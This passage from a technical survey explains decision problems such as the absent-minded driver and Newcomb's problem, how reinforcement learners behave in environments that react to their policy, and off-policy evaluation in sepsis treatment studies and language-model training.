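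Suppose the driver would drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now yields 4 if this is the second exit and 0 if it is the first, so its expected payoff is $\tfrac25\times4=1.6$. Driving on yields 1 if this is the second exit. If it is the first, the driver then reaches the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3, for an average of 2. The expected payoff of driving on is therefore $\tfrac35\times2+\tfrac25\times1=1.6$. Neither action is better, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

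If the probability at the other exit is $q$, and the driver's belief fits it, driving on is better than exiting by

$$\frac{4-6q}{1+q}.$$

The numerator is the slope of $V$ at $q$, and the denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches per trip. So driving on is better when raising $p$ slightly would improve the plan, and exiting is better when lowering $p$ slightly would. At the best plan, neither change would help. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in every finite problem of this kind, the best policy is stable when the driver changes one action at a time.

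The converse is false, because a slope of zero can also mark a lower peak or the bottom of a dip. The blogger dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses Aumann and colleagues' own example of this. It has three exits that look alike and pay 7, 0 and 22, and driving past all of them pays 2. There are three stable policies:

| Probability of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
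|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 |

At 7/30, a driver who takes the choices at the other exits as given cannot do better by changing the choice at this one. The policy is therefore an equilibrium, and a driver who assumes it forecasts correctly and has no reason to depart from it. But a small change in either direction would improve the average trip if the driver made it at every exit.

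The blogger dadadarren also asks why a driver at an exit shouldn't pick the policy of 1/2. A driver following it would calculate at an exit that it is worth 50/7, or about 7.14, while always exiting is worth 7. According to dadadarren, Aumann and colleagues reply that an absent-minded driver can coordinate the exits only before setting out, which dadadarren finds ad hoc. Commenters on the post give a better answer. The 7.14 is an average over arrivals at exits, so a trip that reaches all three exits counts three times, and the average per trip is still 6.5.

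The original problem has the same discrepancy, since the policy of 2/3 is worth 4/3 at the bar and 1.6 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that this kind of shift does not depend on making decisions. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip, the probability that the car will leave at the first exit is 1/2. On reaching an exit, a passenger who can't tell the two apart will think it is the first with probability 2/3, which makes the car's chance of leaving at the first exit 1/3. The probability changes even though the passenger knew beforehand that the car would reach an exit.

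One could avoid the shift by giving each trip equal weight, however many exits the driver reaches on it. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this rule but don't firmly choose between the two. If the driver plans to drive on with probability 2/3, the rule puts the probability of being at the first exit at 2/3. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the driver would prefer to depart from even the best plan. The rule can also lead to bad bets. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the driver decides once or twice, and each decision is whether to take a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one decision and loses $1 if there are two. The bet looks good under the equal-weight rule, so the driver always takes it, winning $1.10 half the time and losing $2 over two bets the other half.

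### What a choice at the exit settles

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein challenge Aumann and colleagues, asking why a driver should believe that a change of action now is "no evidence about future behavior" when identical circumstances may come up again. They regard holding the driver's action at the other exit fixed as one reasonable assumption among several. They also object to Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may have to act first. That game has an additional equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, which no policy can achieve in the original problem, where the driver has to do the same at both exits.

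They then illustrate the disagreement with a computer program that works out the rational policy at each exit. Before the program carries out the result, the driver can let it proceed or replace it with one that will drive on with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program recommends 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, the replacement is worth 1.8 by the earlier calculation, and proceeding is worth 1.6. In this version the driver can control the later exit, so Aumann and colleagues' first observation doesn't apply. But a driver who always accepts this offer will accept it at the first exit too, and so follow a policy worth only 1 a trip.

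Wei Dai's post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, favours a simpler answer. At each exit, the driver can remember or recalculate the best plan and follow it without asking which exit this is. This is the approach of *updateless decision theory*, in which the agent picks the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. Unlike Aumann and colleagues' test, this method also works when the driver can't randomise. The best plan is then to always drive on, but that plan fails their test because a driver who would drive on at the other exit does better by exiting at this one.

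In the comments on Dai's post, one reader lets the choice determine both the policy at every exit and the driver's belief, then maximises the average payoff over arrivals, which gives a probability of 0.53 for driving on. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, get the same figure by treating each destination at each time as a separate possibility.

| What the driver thinks the present choice settles | Probability of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
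|---|---|---|
| The whole policy, judged by trips | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| The action at this exit only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit and any later one | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| The whole policy, judged by arrivals at exits | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The first row is the natural standard for a driver who wants good trips, and Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule. They question whether a driver who reconsiders at the exit can justify keeping to that plan. Aumann and colleagues provide a justification, but it doesn't by itself determine which of several stable plans the driver should follow.

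### Treating one's own choices as evidence

If a choice here is evidence about a choice elsewhere, it may also be evidence about facts that it can't affect. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

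*Causal decision theory* treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, since the choice can't change them, and recommends taking both. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the expected payoff on this view is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, asked how to extend these theories to an agent that acts repeatedly. Let $s$ be a hidden fact, such as what is in the box, and let $h$ be the history so far. To forecast its next observation, the agent needs a probability for $s$, and it can use

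- $\mu(s\mid h)$, which treats only its past actions as evidence (causal);
- $\mu(s\mid h,a)$, which also treats its next action, $a$, as evidence (action-evidential);
- $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$, which treats its whole future policy, $\pi$, as evidence (policy-evidential).

Causal decision theory provably has only one version, because on that view an agent learns nothing about present facts by deciding on a later action. All three kinds of agent work backwards from the end, so they consider only policies that they would actually carry out.

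The two evidential versions disagree about whether to see a doctor in this example. Half of all agents have a parasite, which will cost them 10 unless they pay the doctor 4 to remove it. Among agents that don't see the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time. Petting the kitten is worth 1, but it is evidence of infection, because 80% of infected agents pet a kitten when they meet one and only 20% of healthy agents do. Both kinds of evidential agent would therefore leave the kitten alone, so the doctor is worth the fee if the chance of infection is above 40%.

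The action-evidential agent learns nothing from skipping the doctor, since infected and healthy agents are equally likely to skip. It estimates that 40% of agents are infected and meet no kitten. The other 60% meet one, and of those who leave it alone, one in 21 is infected. This gives a 43% chance of infection, so skipping the doctor is worth −4.3 and the agent pays the fee. Before it acts, the policy-evidential agent concludes that it would leave a kitten alone, and counts this as a sign of health. It estimates a 35% chance of infection, so skipping the doctor is worth −3.5 and it keeps its money.

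The 35% depends on a technical detail of Everitt and colleagues' model. Their formula weights each course of events by how likely the agent is to take the policy's actions along the way. An infected agent who meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and has an even chance of choosing as the policy prescribes. This halves the weight of the most common way to be infected. Without the meaningless choice, the same formula gives 51%, and the policy-evidential agent would also see the doctor. If the agent could condition directly on the fact that it would leave a kitten alone, the chance of infection would be only 20%. So anyone who treats a policy as evidence has to decide how to count what an agent would do in situations it never reaches.

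Everitt and colleagues also let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. Looking and then taking only that box has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking only that box without looking. But an agent that looked wouldn't then take only the opaque box, because taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Both evidential agents therefore choose not to look. In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that penalises taking both boxes. The causal agent buys the contract because it foresees that it would otherwise take both boxes and that the predictor would know. Like Strotz's committed planner, it pays to restrict its own later choices. The evidential agents see no need for the contract.

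Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its agent ends up with the most utility. By that test, causal agents do badly in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents do badly in problems involving kittens, so the paper endorses neither theory.

### Learning when the environment reacts to the policy

A learning agent can run into Newcomb's problem without any decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose an engineer randomly chooses whether a car drives carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and careful driving looks better because it prevents accidents. If the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people adapt to the new policy, as in the Lucas critique.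 They learn that they can safely cut these cars off, so journeys take longer and careful driving prevents fewer accidents than the experiment suggested.

In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward can depend on the policy as well as on the state and the action. The reward for action $a$ is then $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ instead of $R(s,a,s')$. Unlike a game theory model, a Newcomblike decision process doesn't require the other drivers to respond rationally.

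Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $x$. Taking one box is worth $10x$ on average, and taking both is worth $10x+5$. Under any fixed policy, taking both is better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

$$x\cdot 10x+(1-x)(10x+5)=5+5x,$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

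Agents that use Q-learning or Sarsa estimate the value of each action, not of each policy. Suppose such an agent settled on taking one box and occasionally tried taking both. It would find that taking both yields 15 and taking one yields 10, so it would start taking both more often. The predictor would respond to the new policy, making each action less valuable, but taking both would still yield 5 more than taking one. The agent can therefore settle only on always taking both, which yields 5 instead of 10.

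A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can settle only on a ratifiable one, at least in the states it keeps visiting, under two conditions:

1. In the long run, the agent almost always picks an action whose estimated value is at or very near the highest.
2. If the policy settles, the agent's estimates approach the true values under that policy.

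Simple versions of Q-learning and Sarsa store a separate estimate for each state and action. They meet the second condition if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment that responds smoothly to its policy. Such an environment always has at least one ratifiable policy. An environment that responds abruptly may have none, just as no forecast was correct when officials imposed distancing as soon as the forecast passed one half.

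An agent that stops exploring must meet a weaker requirement. The actions it keeps taking must be equally good, but the actions it has given up may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including always taking one box. So an agent that explores too little might keep the 10 that a more thorough agent would lose.

### Stable policies can be the best or the worst

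The following table gives the best and the ratifiable policies in Newcomb's problem and three other examples from Bell and colleagues, with each policy's average reward in brackets.

| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one box (10) | always both boxes (5) |
| Coordination game | always *a* (2) | always *a* (2); always *b* (1); *a* one-third of the time (0.67) |
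| Death in Damascus | each city half the time (5) | each city half the time (5) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | always the same move (0) | each move a third of the time (−3) |

In the coordination game, the agent and a partner with the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If each chooses *a* with probability $x$, *a* is worth $2x$ and *b* is worth $1-x$. The two are equally good at $x=1/3$, so that policy is ratifiable, but it earns less than any other policy.

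In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities. Death knows the agent's policy but not its choice, and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and nothing otherwise, so its best policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent again follows the agent's policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that always plays rock draws every game, but paper would beat the opponent's rock, so the policy isn't ratifiable. Mixing the moves evenly is ratifiable because every move then does equally badly.

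Even if an agent accurately forecasts its own policy and responds optimally to that forecast, this therefore guarantees very little about how well it will do. The policy improvement theorem provides a guarantee for ordinary environments, but its proof assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where changing the policy also changes what is in the box.

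### When learning never settles

An agent may be unable to learn a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy agent always favours one action, so it can't choose between two cities with equal probability. In Death in Damascus, it can't settle on any policy. If it explores 1% of the time, Death can nearly always predict where it will go on a given day, even if it visits each city equally often over many years. Its average reward is therefore about 0.2 instead of 5.

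A *softmax* agent can mix its actions, giving higher probabilities to those with higher estimates. It gradually becomes more sensitive to differences between the estimates. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which an agent caught in Aleppo still gets a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agent reliably learned this policy if its sensitivity increased slowly enough, but often failed to if it increased faster.

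Slow change isn't always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time, but an agent close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that if a softmax agent keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for every action, and has a sensitivity that increases without limit, it almost surely never settles on any policy.

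In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, Bell and colleagues' ε-greedy agents kept switching moves, staying with each one for longer than the last. An agent that has mostly been playing rock finds that paper does best, so it switches to paper, and later to scissors for the same reason. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither the agent's policy nor the long-run share of each move ever settles, but they haven't proved it. With 1% exploration, an agent that plays the same move almost every time draws most of its games and averages about −0.09, compared with −3 for the ratifiable policy. An agent that fails to settle therefore does much better here than one that settles, whereas in Death in Damascus it loses nearly everything.

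They do prove a result for problems with a single state and agents that almost always pick the action with the highest estimate. If each action's long-run share settles, all the actions with a positive share must be equally good when the agent always takes them. The two cities meet this condition, since always going to either one means certain death. Taking one box and taking both boxes do not, because always taking one earns 10 and always taking both earns 5.

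A learner that estimated the value of whole policies would in principle avoid these problems. It would discover that policies that take one box earn more, without comparing the two actions under a fixed policy. Bell and colleagues mention some early work on such learners but say it is not yet clear how practical this approach is. They expect most real environments to react only partly to the policy, so they suggest extending existing methods to detect and correct these failures.

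### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, from 2023, forecasts its own later actions where AIXI assumes optimal ones. After a history $h$, it picks

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $\xi$ is its forecast of the environment and $\zeta$ is its forecast of its own later actions, which it updates as it watches itself act. The formula resembles Expected Sarsa with a learned prediction in place of a known policy. Self-AIXI makes only the next choice the best one, but because it makes every choice that way, its forecast of itself improves as well.

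The proof that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI requires accurate self-prediction, which a Bayesian forecaster can normally guarantee only if it gave the true policy some probability at the start. The theorem also needs a condition on the agent's forecasts for histories it doesn't reach, because accurate forecasts of the actions it actually takes aren't enough. Like the parcel driver who always takes the back road, an agent that underestimates its willingness to pay the toll may never reach the junction and find out.

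The result also assumes that the agent affects the environment only through its actions. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2025 paper on embedded agents. Each of their agents uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions, so its next action can be evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that run similar programs. The paper shows that such agents can cooperate in situations where agents that treat themselves as separate from the world cannot. It also proves that idealised versions of these agents can form consistent predictions of one another, even though the predictions are mutual.

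Consistent predictions can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose two copies of an agent play the coordination game and both expect *b*. If each treats the other's choice as independent of its own, *a* looks worthless and both keep choosing *b*, for a reward of 1. If each instead thinks that choosing *a* would mean its copy had also chosen *a* with a probability above one half, *a* looks better and both switch to it, for a reward of 2. Copies that have only chosen *b* have no record of what happens when one of them chooses *a*, so they can't tell from experience which belief is right.

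## Predicting one policy from the record of another, from 2000

An agent with no experience of a policy may still have records of someone following a different one. A hospital considering a new way of dosing patients, for example, has years of records of how its doctors dosed them. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy, the behaviour policy, to predict what would happen under another, the target policy. Q-learning does this only for the optimal policy.

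In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins showed how to predict the result of a sequence of treatments from records in which each treatment depended on how the patient had responded so far. In effect, his method estimates the world model $\mu$ from the records and then sums over histories with the new treatment policy as $\pi$. The method requires a good estimate of how patients respond at every step.

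### Reweighting the record

*Importance sampling* needs no world model to predict one policy's results from the record of another. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) traces the technique to 1949 and its use in off-policy learning to *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000).

Let $b$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the target policy. The world's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one divides the probability of a complete history under $\pi$ by its probability under $b$:

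$$w(h_n)=\frac{\mu(h_n\mid h,\pi)}{\mu(h_n\mid h,b)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{b(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before it. The forecast for the target policy is then

$$P(X\mid h,\pi)=\sum_{h_n} I_X(h_n)\,w(h_n)\,\mu(h_n\mid h,b),$$

which is the average of $I_X w$ over histories that the behaviour policy produces. To estimate it, one multiplies each recorded outcome by its weight and takes the mean.

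The parcel driver's colleague takes the tunnel 80% of the time, and the driver takes it 30%. A tunnel trip in the colleague's record therefore has a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and a bridge trip 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. In 1,000 typical motorway trips, the colleague delivers 760 parcels through the tunnel and 80 over the bridge, which gives the raw figure of 0.84. After weighting, they count as 285 and 280, which gives the correct forecast of 0.565.

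With few trips, the estimate can exceed 100%. If the colleague made ten trips, seven through the tunnel and three over the bridge, and every parcel arrived, the estimated chance of delivery would be 131%. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trips, which gives 100% here, but it introduces some bias. With only one trip on record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trip's outcome, so on average it equals the colleague's delivery rate of 0.84. The bias disappears as the record grows, and Precup and colleagues note that the weighted version is often more stable in practice.

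They also introduced a *per-decision* version for tasks with rewards along the way. It weights each reward only by the choices that came before it, since later choices can't have affected it.

### What the record has to contain

In each state, the behaviour policy must sometimes take each action the target policy would take there. This is the *coverage condition*. Precup and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action in every state. If the colleague never used the bridge, every recorded trip would have a weight of 0.3. Ordinary importance sampling would then give 0.285 and the weighted version 0.95, and neither is close to 0.565. The weights should average about 1, so an average of 0.3 is at least a sign that something is missing.

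The calculation also needs the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. If the driver thought the colleague took the tunnel 90% of the time, the ordinary estimate would be 0.81. A computer program can log its probabilities. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that nobody knows the exact policy behind human doctors' decisions, so researchers have to estimate it from the same records. Precup and colleagues proposed a method, *tree backup*, that doesn't use these probabilities but still requires the behaviour policy to keep trying every action.

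Finally, as with the dialysis records, there must be no unrecorded cause that influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the colleague listens to the traffic news and takes the bridge only when the bridge is clear, which is on 20% of days. On those days 80% of parcels sent over the bridge arrive on time, and on other days 30% would, so the average is still 40%. But the colleague's record includes bridge trips only from clear days, and weighting it gives a forecast of 0.845 for a driver who ignores the news.

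Recording the traffic news would remove the hidden cause but reveal a gap in coverage, because the colleague never takes the bridge on busy days. Medical records have the same problem. The more details researchers include about each patient, the less likely they are to find similar patients whom doctors treated differently.

### Long sequences

Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the same one. A record matches the target policy only if it contains that action 20 times in a row, which happens on average once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, records. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all the others get zero. The estimate is still right on average, but a set of 100,000 records has about a 91% chance of containing no match.

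More of the records are usable when the two policies are more alike. If the behaviour policy takes the target policy's action 90% of the time, about 12% of 20-step records match the target policy at every step, but only about one 100-step record in 38,000 does.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of records if all weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single record dominates. For the colleague's 1,000 trips it is about 390, so they are worth roughly 390 of the driver's own. If each trip involved ten such choices in a row, one of the driver's own trips would be worth about 12,000 of the colleague's.

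Per-decision weighting helps with rewards that arrive early. It does nothing for an outcome such as survival, which becomes known only at the end.

### Using a model or counting visits

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the record to correct it. For a single choice, if $\hat q(a)$ is the model's forecast after action $a$, and $R_i$ is the outcome of trip $i$, the estimate is

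$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat q(a)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,[R_i-\hat q(a_i)].$$

Suppose the driver's model puts the chance of success at 0.90 through the tunnel and 0.60 over the bridge, and its forecast for the driver is 0.69. In the colleague's record, the success rate is 0.05 higher than the model predicts for the tunnel and 0.20 lower for the bridge. The weighted average of these errors is −0.125, and adding it to the forecast gives 0.565.

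The estimate is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If the model is good, the estimate also varies less, because the weights multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes. For a sequence, the estimator makes this correction at every step, working backwards from the end. But the weights still multiply across steps, so a bad model combined with a long sequence can make the result useless. A hidden cause can also make both the model and the action probabilities wrong.

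Qiang Liu and colleagues proposed another approach in 2018, which weights single steps instead of whole histories. If $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state $s$, the weight of a recorded step is

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}.$$

In the 20-step example, suppose that each reward depends only on the present action and the one before. The target policy is always in the state "just took the right action". The random policy is in that state half the time and takes the right action again in half of those cases. So about a quarter of recorded steps are usable, each with a weight of 4, whereas only one whole record in a million was usable before. However, the researcher has to estimate how often the target policy would visit each state, and the estimate fails if the state omits relevant history.

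*Fitted Q-evaluation* also avoids multiplying weights. It repeatedly applies the Expected Sarsa rule to the stored records, using the target policy's probabilities, until the estimates settle. Its results vary less than those of importance sampling, but they depend on how well the program estimates the value of actions that are rare in the record.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Treatment includes intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described a program that had learned a dosing policy from hospital records.

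They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Each of the two treatments had five levels, giving 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, reduced by 1% for each step of delay. They built a model from 80% of 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital and used policy iteration to find its best policy, excluding treatments that doctors had rarely given in a particular state. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients and kept the policy that had the highest cautious estimate of performance on the remaining 20%.

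They then tested this policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that the program would choose its recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. The median estimate was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'.

These values can be converted roughly into death rates. Over a typical stay of about 14 steps, a policy that saved every patient would have a value of about 87. On that scale, 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that these hospitals recorded, and 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths. If the weighting favoured patients with short stays, whose outcomes are discounted less, 84.5 would imply more deaths, but it would then describe an unusual group of patients.

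Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had already found this kind of selection when they tested a similar policy on records from the same Boston database. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Aldo Faisal were among the paper's authors. Their test policy always took its recommended action, so only patients who had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout their stay had a weight above zero:

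| Policy | Test patients with any weight | Average stay in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 of 3,855 | 3.7 |
| Doctors' most common action in each state | 167 of 3,855 | 6 |
| Doctors' actual treatment | all 3,855 | 13 |

Even these counts overstate the effective sample size, because the remaining weights were unequal. The second row also shows that a policy can resemble the doctors' as closely as any fixed rule could and still match very few complete stays.

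The choice of estimator changed the ranking of policies. Estimates that were not divided by the sum of the weights fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted per-decision estimator favoured never treating anyone, because the only patients who matched that policy were those who had not needed treatment. A weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but it relied on a model that greatly overestimated that policy's value. The model's estimate was about 70, but with the discounting in this test, even a death rate of zero would have been worth only about 50 for stays of normal length.

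The way researchers group patients into states also affects which policy the program learns. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The policies learned from the later groupings agreed with the policy from the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

The AI Clinician paper also offered as evidence that patients whose doses were close to the program's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in their data for a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to be right.

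Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the published evaluation in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in most of its 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases, because a patient's death after standard treatment hardly counted against the program if the program would have treated the patient differently. They also trained their own version on 5,366 patients and described one whom it would have left untreated through hours of low blood pressure. This was weaker evidence, since their model and patients differed from those in the original work.

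Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that weighting had restricted the no-drug estimate to the healthiest patients, so it was not comparable with the others. They said the program's score did not have this fault, because the program recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. When they simulated the doctors' policy in their model, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. They also stressed that the program was a research demonstration, far from ready for use on patients.

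These replies leave the main problem unsolved. Policies other than the no-drug policy can also benefit from the selection of healthier patients, and few stays may match the program's recommendations throughout even if doctors sometimes follow them in most states. If doctors independently followed the recommendation half the time, only one 13-step stay in 8,192 would match at every step. The simulation tested the model under the doctors' policy, which had produced the data, so it is much weaker evidence of the model's accuracy under a different policy. These problems don't show that the program's advice was bad, but as Komorowski and colleagues wrote, little can be inferred where the two policies differ.

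### Medical evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Later studies report their effective sample sizes more openly, but the sizes are still very small. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested policies on 500 patients. The effective sample size was 1.0 for both a random policy and one learned with a form of Sarsa. Under the learned policy, one patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500, even though the researchers had limited how much any one step could contribute. Incomplete records are another problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examined sepsis data in which about 72% of patients lacked a complete treatment record for the period studied, mostly because they had left intensive care early. These patients are likely to be healthier, so dropping them would distort the estimate.

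Shorter sequences and more patients don't necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs to prevent blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions for each patient. The effective sample size for importance sampling was still 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people. Doctors gave the most common of the six treatments 35 times as often as the rarest, so actions that the learned policy favoured could be scarce in the record.

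Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which at first suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors'. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. The estimated gain was 0.0101, and the probability of so large a result by chance was 0.0002. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's reward the amount predicted from their condition on arrival. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

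This subtraction shouldn't change the true difference between any two fixed policies, because it takes the same amount from a patient's reward whichever treatment the patient gets. The fall therefore suggests that differences in how ill patients were had inflated the first estimate of the gain from treatment, although training on the new reward may also have changed the learned policy. By Rhee's cautious estimate, the adjustment could also have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, but the estimated gain fell by 75%.

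### Training language models on another policy's answers

Off-policy data is also a problem in reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the choices that led to good answers more likely. The model's policy gives a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The usual training methods assume that the current policy wrote the answers.

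Developers often use one program to write answers quickly and another to update the model. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they run the same model, so training that appeared to be on-policy was off-policy. In extreme cases, one program gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0.

Importance sampling can correct for this, but its weights can become very large because answers are long. If the training program makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the writing program does, the answer's weight is about 21,000. Yao and colleagues used *truncated importance sampling*, which caps the weights. The cap prevents a few tokens or answers from dominating an update, but it makes the correction inexact.

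Developers create a larger mismatch when they save time by letting the model keep writing answers during training. By the time an answer reaches the trainer, the model that wrote it is out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with answers from up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size fell, and then the model's accuracy suddenly collapsed. Their solution is to scale updates in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, and to adjust how the trainer compares rewards so that the updates vary less. On a tool-use task, with answers up to two updates old, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

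Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two sources of mismatch. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 updates. In one condition, the writing program used heavily rounded numbers. In another, it kept using the original model throughout. Besides truncated importance sampling, they tested *score centring*. When a model trains on its own answers and all are equally good, the pushes towards different tokens cancel out on average. With another policy's answers they don't, so the model drifts, and score centring subtracts this drift. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were correct after training:

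| Correction | Rounded numbers | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model started at 8.2%, and ordinary on-policy training raised it to 46.5%. Uncorrected training on outdated answers left it worse than before training. The test used only 64 puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little, but the best of these corrections reached 32.0%, which suggests that it recovered only part of the loss.

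Li and colleagues explain that an outdated model does more damage than rounding because each flawed update moves the current model further from the one that wrote the answers, which makes the next update worse. The error from rounding stays about the same size throughout training. In a larger model, importance sampling began to fail at update 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples.

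Other work suggests that the age of the answers matters less than how much the model has changed since writing them. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that developers who wait twice as long between updates to the model that writes the answers must roughly halve the size of each training step to keep training stable. GRPO is a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained five language models in a few large stages (four, for example), generating all the answers for each stage before training on them. By loosening the usual limits on updates and discarding some harmful ones, they matched or exceeded standard GRPO's results in about half the time. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) also reports results at least as good as GRPO's on mathematics and programming.

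Researchers still disagree about the best correction. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that capping or discarding extreme weights sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposed reducing the size of training steps over time. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) instead used a cap that is stricter for tokens the model is confident about. This cap gave the best average score on five mathematics tests for each of three models.

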